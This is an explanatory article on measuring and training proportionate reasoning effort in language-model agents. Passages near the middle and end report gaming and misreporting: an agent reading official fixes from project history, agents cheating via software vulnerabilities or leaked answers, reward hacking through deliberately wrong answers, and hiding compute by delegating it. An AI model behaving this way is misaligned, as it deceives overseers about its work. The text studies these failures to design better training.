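Quadrupling the effort is correct only for estimates like this one. If each check halves the remaining risk of an error, as in the earlier paperclip example, halving the accepted risk takes only one more check. Each task therefore needs its own reference. For measuring how a language model performs over repeated runs, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) provides a simple program that keeps sampling until its confidence interval is narrow enough or its token budget runs out. A tester could give an agent the same job and compare the number of samples it takes with the number the program takes.

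### Obstacles

Tokens are a poor common unit for measuring effort. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and have different prices per token, and each step an agent takes adds charges for processing its history again. On terminal tasks it could always solve, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning turned off as at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls to the model instead of 5.4. Costs can also differ at the same effort level. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that explicitly asked for high effort cost about one cent more per call than requests that left the setting at its default, which is also high.

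Spending is easier to compare, but it leaves out the time users spend waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, and waiting made up over 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on terminal tasks. Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failed test cut the bill by 4.8% compared with always using the highest, and cut the total including waiting by 19.5%. These totals assume that the user sits and waits, and someone who leaves the agent running overnight loses much less time.

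Estimates of the best stopping point made in hindsight are also noisy. In the traces that Guan and colleagues cut short, continuing past the best stopping point appeared to lower accuracy by an average of 9.0 percentage points when they sampled 16 answers at each possible stop, but by 11.1 when they sampled 4. The smaller sample picked the same best stop 52% of the time, and more samples might reduce the estimated loss further. The same problem affects their estimate that ideal early exits could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14% of the tokens, compared with 35% for an ideal token limit on each question. Early exits are chosen separately for every trace, which gives them more chances to benefit from luck.

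Tasks without a checkable answer have no obvious best stopping point. A tester can't count how many faults remain in a real contract, but can plant errors in one and ask the agent for a review that misses at most one in five of them, then at most one in twenty. If the agent reads the contract equally closely both times, it probably isn't adjusting its effort to the allowed miss rate. The test shows only how the agent handles the kinds of errors the tester thought to plant.

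Developers who optimise for a published measure may improve the score without improving the agent. An agent can lower its tokens per correct answer by abandoning hard questions, or lower its Kuiper score by making its effort constant. It can also raise its success rate by looking up the answers. On one set of software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort was 77.3% with the history available and 59.1% after Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, so some of the apparent benefit of effort came from looking up solutions.

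Developers could game the tolerance test too, by training an agent to recognise the database task and apply the formula. Testers can make this harder by varying the task and keeping some versions secret. They can also report several measures together, since an agent that abandons hard questions to save tokens will lose accuracy.

### Calibrated confidence and calibrated effort

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. An agent can have calibrated confidence without calibrated effort, and the reverse:

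| Records checked for a 2-point margin | Margin reported at 95% confidence | Confidence | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,401 | 2 points | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| 10,000 | 1 point | Calibrated | Too much |
| 100 | 10 points | Calibrated | Too little |
| 2,401 | 0.5 points | Overconfident | Calibrated |

The agent that checked only 100 records reported its margin honestly, so the company at least knows that the estimate needs more work. The agent that claimed a margin of 0.5 points did the right amount of work, but the company may rely on precision that the estimate doesn't have.

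Testers therefore have to measure an agent's confidence and effort separately. They test confidence by comparing what the agent says about its results with how often it is right, and effort by comparing when it stops with when it should have stopped. Zhang and colleagues' search agents nearly always recognised useless results, yet most of them kept searching, so better judgement of the evidence would have helped them very little.

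The two can also fail together. Suppose a user accepts a 5% risk of error, and an agent stops as soon as it is 95% sure. If it is right only 85% of the time when it is that sure, it will stop too early on many tasks even though it follows its stopping rule. Telling it to try harder may reduce errors on some tasks and waste effort on others, whereas correcting its confidence would fix the cause.

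## Training proportionate effort

If an agent works too long, stops too soon or misjudges its own certainty, its developer can change the instructions or the harness, or train the model further. Reasoning models get many of their habits from reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the standard version, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, regardless of length.

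Suppose a model can work on each of two problems briefly or at length:

| Problem | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% correct with 500 tokens | 96% correct with 4,000 tokens |
| Hard | 5% correct with 500 tokens | 60% correct with 8,000 tokens |

A reward for correctness alone favours the long attempt on both problems. On the easy problem, 3,500 more tokens raise the average reward by only 0.01, but there is no penalty for using them. A wrong answer also earns the same reward as an admission of failure, so a model that has found nothing gets a higher average reward by guessing.

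### Putting a price on tokens

The simplest remedy is to subtract a price for each token. The average rewards are then:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.76 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

At a penalty of 0.05, the model does best by working briefly on the easy problem and at length on the hard one. At 0.10, it gives up on the hard one. Any penalty between about 0.003 and 0.073 gives the sensible result here, but a training set has thousands of problems, and one penalty may not suit them all.

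Giving up is sometimes the right choice. If a correct answer is worth $1 and 1,000 tokens cost 10 cents, the long attempt on the hard problem costs 80 cents and, with a 60% chance of success, returns only 60 cents on average. If a correct answer is worth $100 and tokens cost the same, the right price per 1,000 tokens is 0.001 of the answer's value, and even the long attempt on the easy problem is worthwhile. The right price therefore depends on the stakes, which the developer doesn't know during training.

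Many researchers instead make the length penalty depend on difficulty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems, which need long solutions, and too lenient on easy ones. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of eight attempts that succeed. The longest attempt receives the full penalty and the shortest receives none. The full penalty is close to 1 when nearly all attempts succeed, 0.29 when half do and 0.02 when one in eight does. Early in training, the original model also writes the first few hundred tokens of each solution, so that the model in training doesn't learn to skip the opening steps.

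On four sets of mathematics problems, this method cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 7,431 tokens to 3,293, and accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. A method with a uniform penalty averaged 4,484 tokens and scored 65.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the uniform method also lacked the protected openings.

*PACE* reduces the length penalty on harder problems. When every attempt fails, the penalty is zero and all attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about when to give up. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a version that reduces the penalty only for correct answers. Wrong answers close to the maximum length always receive the full penalty.

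Other methods avoid choosing a per-token penalty. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training until the average response fits a chosen budget. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems with one shared budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three. The model isn't penalized for tokens within the budget, but any it uses on one problem are unavailable for the next. If the two problems above shared 8,500 tokens, the model would do best to use 500 on the easy one and 8,000 on the hard one.

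Users with different stakes need different prices, and DeepSeek's developers found a way to offer them in a single model. As their technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains, each training prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the price of reasoning tokens falls exponentially as b rises:

price = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

where k₀ is the price at the lowest level, b_min, and τ sets how fast the price falls. Training compares each response only with others at the same level, so a low-effort answer doesn't lose to a high-effort one just because the second had more time.

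When each token carries a penalty, the model should stop when the expected improvement from the next token equals that penalty, which is the value-of-computation rule. If that improvement halves every 1,000 tokens, halving the penalty adds 1,000 tokens to the best length. Equal steps in the effort level should therefore add roughly equal amounts of reasoning. In tests on eight benchmarks, raising the level from 25 to 100 made responses two to three times as long. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on a set of very hard competition problems but by only 1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond. For coding agents, accuracy sometimes fell from one level to the next higher one.

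### Training to a stated length

A model without special training follows a token budget poorly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to do better. They added "Think for n tokens" to each problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

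reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |n − length|

The trained model's average length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics and within 20–40% on other subjects. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cuts off or extends reasoning from outside, because it had learned to plan solutions that fit the limit.

This reward also trains the model to fill its budget. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens and the model has a correct answer after 1,000, stopping there reduces its reward by 0.6. Aggarwal and Welleck's second version treats n as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing. This version often needed as little as half the tokens for the same or better accuracy. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a Korean reasoning model, describes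 training with the exact-length reward first and then the maximum-length reward.

A penalty for exceeding a budget can also teach a model to quit. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a controller can avoid the penalty by stopping before it has solved the problem. Its reward therefore penalises wrong answers both when the controller exceeds the budget and when it stops with much of the budget unused.

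### Learning a limit that nobody stated

Most developers cap the length of responses during training simply to save money. A response that reaches the cap without an answer gets a reward of 0. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to stop near this cap even when they are later allowed far longer responses. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on AIME problems before and after training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

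| Token limit in the test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at a limit of 8k tokens would see a gain of 41 points and miss a loss of 22 points at 64k. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three small models with two caps each. With a 64k limit, the original Qwen model used 27,000 tokens on average, and the version trained with an 8k cap used 6,000. Making a trained model continue with the word "Wait" didn't restore the lost accuracy, so training had done more than make it stop early.

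The cause seems to be training on cut-off responses, which taught the model to stop before it had finished. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the original model on its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it scored 83.0% at 64k. When they instead used equally short responses, made by cutting longer solutions at 4,000 tokens and adding a forced correct answer, it scored 40.4%.

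No remedy that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested fully preserved both the improvement at 8k and the accuracy at 64k. Forcing an answer from cut-off responses during training, instead of scoring them 0, preserved accuracy at 64k (77.2%) but lost the improvement at 8k. Penalising the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour gave a compromise, with 32.4% accuracy at 8k and 70.1% at 64k. The researchers suggest that training with several caps might work better, but they did not test it.

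The learned limit can help where long reasoning adds little. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with the 8k cap used 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150 and scored only 2.2 points lower at the largest limit.

### Teaching the model where to stop

Prices and caps act on the whole response, so the model has to work out for itself which tokens were unnecessary. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *SETTLE*, train the stopping decision directly:

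1. Collect 1,000 complete reasoning traces from the model.
2. Force a short answer at up to 40 points in each trace.
3. Label a point "stop" if its answer and every later one agree with the final answer. Label it "continue" otherwise.
4. Train the model to give a high probability to the token that ends its reasoning at the "stop" points and a low one at the "continue" points, while keeping its other predictions close to the original model's.

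In one trace about a pie chart, the model first reached the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed its answer to 106, and returned to 107 for good at 1,573 tokens. The method labels only the points from there onwards as "stop". Stopping earlier could have given the right answer here, but the model hadn't yet settled on it, and other answers that look just as good at that stage turn out to be wrong. The labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the method also teaches the model to stop when further reasoning wouldn't change a wrong answer.

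On MATH-500, Settle cut Qwen3-4B's average from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the original model used slightly more tokens on average than with Settle and scored only 87.7%. When trained to imitate traces cut at the first settled answer, the model scored 87.5%, compared with 93.6% for a shorter-reasoning version of Settle that used the same number of tokens.

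Settle's stopping signal depends on more than the number of tokens used. Brown and colleagues paired correct answers at the same token count, one that lasted and one that later changed. The trained model's probability of stopping identified the lasting answer in about 70% of pairs, while the original model's did no better than chance. Unlike early-exit methods that force answers partway through, the trained model makes no extra checks in use. The token savings carried over to other tests better than the accuracy did. On Minerva, another set of technical problems, token use fell by 49%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points. When a server handled 32 problems at once, total time fell by only 7%.

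In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to check a model's decision to stop reasoning. The classifier first learns to recognise when an answer forced early will match the final one. The model then learns to propose stopping points, and reinforcement learning rewards it for early proposals that give the correct answer. In use, the model stops only if the classifier accepts its proposal. Across two medical and two mathematics benchmarks, responses averaged 1,290 tokens, compared with 4,799 under ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was 74.2% rather than 74.9%. With a plain length penalty, responses averaged about 3,400 tokens and accuracy was 72.8%.

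Two details make these savings less certain. The paper describes building the fine-tuning examples from MATH-500, one of the four test sets, so the large reduction there, from 3,962 tokens to 635, may not carry over to new problems. During training, ESTAR also accepts the first proposed stop that gives the correct answer, even if the answer has not settled. This can reward stopping on a lucky guess, since a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. The classifier may catch some of these stops when the system is in use.

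### Making confidence usable

A rule such as "stop at 95% confidence" needs a model with calibrated confidence, but ordinary reinforcement learning rewards confident guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and use the reward

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

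Without the first term, the model could get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards create this incentive and finds that models can learn to exploit it on some questions in ordinary datasets.

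Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from several documents, after removing some of the documents. Their training produced a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same. On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still too large for a 95% confidence threshold to be reliable.

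A model that checks its confidence after every step and stops the first time it passes 95% will tend to stop on an overestimate, much as repeated significance tests produce false alarms. Training confidence only at the end of complete responses doesn't prepare the model for this. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer, which is closer to what a stopping rule needs.

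### Training search agents when to answer

Search agents have to learn both to leave a useless source and to keep searching until they have enough evidence. Rewarding only correct answers can make them worse at the second. *DoGBench* cites a study in which agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *EchoSpec* (2026), after only 100 steps of such training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer between 3% and 14% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, down from 47%. Every training question had an answer, so declining was never rewarded.

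*EchoSpec* also shows that agents can stop on weak evidence. When the number of search results echoing the same claim rose from one to eight, the share of runs that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%. The agents weighed the primary evidence well once they had it, but the echoes filled the top results and led them to stop searching early. An agent trained to use fewer searches could become more vulnerable to this.

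Two methods give more specific guidance during training. *SAAS* (2026) has the agent attempt each question with and without search, to find out whether it can answer without searching. It repeats the comparison as the agent improves, because a question that needed a search early in training may not need one later. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) inserts an instruction to stop when several results in a row have low value. If the agent tries to stop while results are still useful and it isn't yet confident of the correct answer, the method tells it to continue for one more step.

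*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced but did not eliminate the searches agents made after finding all the relevant documents. Agents used some of the remaining searches to check that a candidate answer met every condition in the question. In one failure, the agent had the evidence and needed only to do a calculation, but it stopped after 13 searches without answering. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, tried to verify every condition and used all 200 steps without answering.

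### How the training can go wrong

An agent may learn to skip checks that the user needs. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and training subtracts 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens used. A check that takes 1,000 tokens and prevents a wrong answer 2% of the time adds 0.02 to the expected reward but subtracts 0.05, so training will remove it. Removing it is right if a wrong answer only forfeits the reward, but not if it also does damage worth 20 times as much. The developer has to include that damage in the reward, or the agent will learn to take risks the user wouldn't accept.

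Some methods target how much a model checks its work. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises reflection by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) spreads the length penalty over the steps of a trace according to how much each one helps to reach the correct answer. A check that finds no error may contribute little by this measure, even if such checks are worth making on average. Training on tasks with planted errors would give useful checks a better chance of offsetting the length penalty.

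If training penalizes only reasoning tokens, a model could also hide its work by reasoning in its visible answer, putting the work into a long program or delegating it to another agent. It would look efficient while using just as much compute. The harness should therefore count all the compute used by the agent and by anything it starts.

Reports have the same problem. If the reward depends on the agent stating that it met a 2-point margin, the easiest way to earn it is to make that statement without doing the checks. These are predictions from how the rewards work, but related behaviour is common. DeepSeek's report describes agents that frequently tried to cheat during training, for example by exploiting software vulnerabilities or obtaining leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages.

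### Training on a stated tolerance

None of the training methods above uses a margin of error stated in the task. A scoring scheme by Kalai and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues build on, comes closest. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. For a user who accepts a 5% risk of error, t is 0.95 and a wrong answer loses 19 points. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if the answer is more than 95% likely to be right.

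This scheme teaches a model when to answer but not when to stop working. Suppose the user accepts a 20% risk of error, so a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining earns 0. If the model is already 90% sure, answering now earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. A perfect check would let it decline whenever it was wrong, which raises the average to 0.9. The model therefore still gains 0.4 by checking, even though its risk of error is already within the user's tolerance.

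Adding a fixed price for effort isn't enough. In the database task, suppose that an estimate within the margin earns 1, an estimate outside it earns 0, and the price is 0.048 per 1,000 records. In the worst case, where half the records are faulty, that price makes 2,401 records the best choice for a 2-point margin. For other margins, it makes the agent do the wrong amount of work:

| Margin | Records needed for 95% | Records that maximise the reward | Chance of being within the margin |
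|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 601 | 960 | 98.7% |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 2,401 | 95% |
| 1 point | 9,604 | about 4,540 | 82% |

The agent would check too many records for the loose margin and too few for the strict one. The developer could correct this by cutting the effort penalty to a quarter each time the margin halves, but only because this task has a formula relating the margin to the number of records needed.

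For other tasks, a developer could borrow *LACONIC*'s idea of adjusting a penalty until the agent meets a target, but use a target error rate instead of a target length. If an agent with a 5% tolerance is wrong 2% of the time, the developer raises the penalty on effort for that tolerance. If it is wrong 9% of the time, the developer lowers it. This discourages both excess work and excess error. The developer needs many attempts at each tolerance to measure the error rate reliably. In a group of 16, an agent with a true error rate of 5% will make at least one mistake more than half the time, which puts its measured rate above 5%.

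Such training would also need:

- **Varied tolerances.** The same task should appear with loose and strict margins. Otherwise the agent may learn one amount of work, as Zavidnyi and colleagues' models learned one length.
- **Outcomes checked from outside.** The developer should compare each estimate with a true value that the agent can't see or change, and ignore the agent's own claim of success.
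- **Tolerances the agent can't meet.** The agent should earn credit for reporting the margin it reached when the budget is too small, and lose credit for overstating it.

Models can learn some of the skills that proportionate effort requires. L1 shows that a model can learn to follow a stated length, DeepSeek's training shows that it can adjust its work to a stated effort level, and Damani and colleagues show that it can learn to report calibrated confidence on familiar questions. It is unknown whether a model trained on database margins would do the right amount of work on a contract review, and the weaker calibration on unfamiliar datasets is a reason for doubt.

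### Should the harness keep the rule?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have the harness decide when to stop. A person can read such a rule, test it and change it in an afternoon. If a harness caps a model at 8,000 tokens and the next task needs 64,000, the user can raise the cap, whereas a model trained to stay under 8,000 tokens may no longer be able to use the extra ones. A harness rule is also harder for the agent to game, and the enforced five-result rule worked better for most search agents than any instruction.

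But a simple rule can perform worse than a trained one. Settle scored 7 points higher than a fixed cap that used slightly more tokens, because it stopped at a different place on each problem. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that a limit enforced from outside the model controlled the length of its reasoning better than instructions in the prompt did, but the best limit varied greatly between tasks and models. One model did best on average with no reasoning at all. A developer who enforces a limit therefore has to find the best one for each model and type of task.

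The choice depends on what the harness can observe. In the database task, it can count the records and calculate the margin, so it doesn't need to rely on the agent's judgement. In a contract review, it can confirm that the agent opened every clause but not that the agent understood them, so the agent's training matters more. The two approaches can also work together. As in ESTAR, a trained model can propose to stop, and the harness can accept if the evidence meets the tolerance or send the agent back to work if it doesn't. The harness then needs a limit on refusals, because an agent that cannot meet the tolerance would otherwise never finish.
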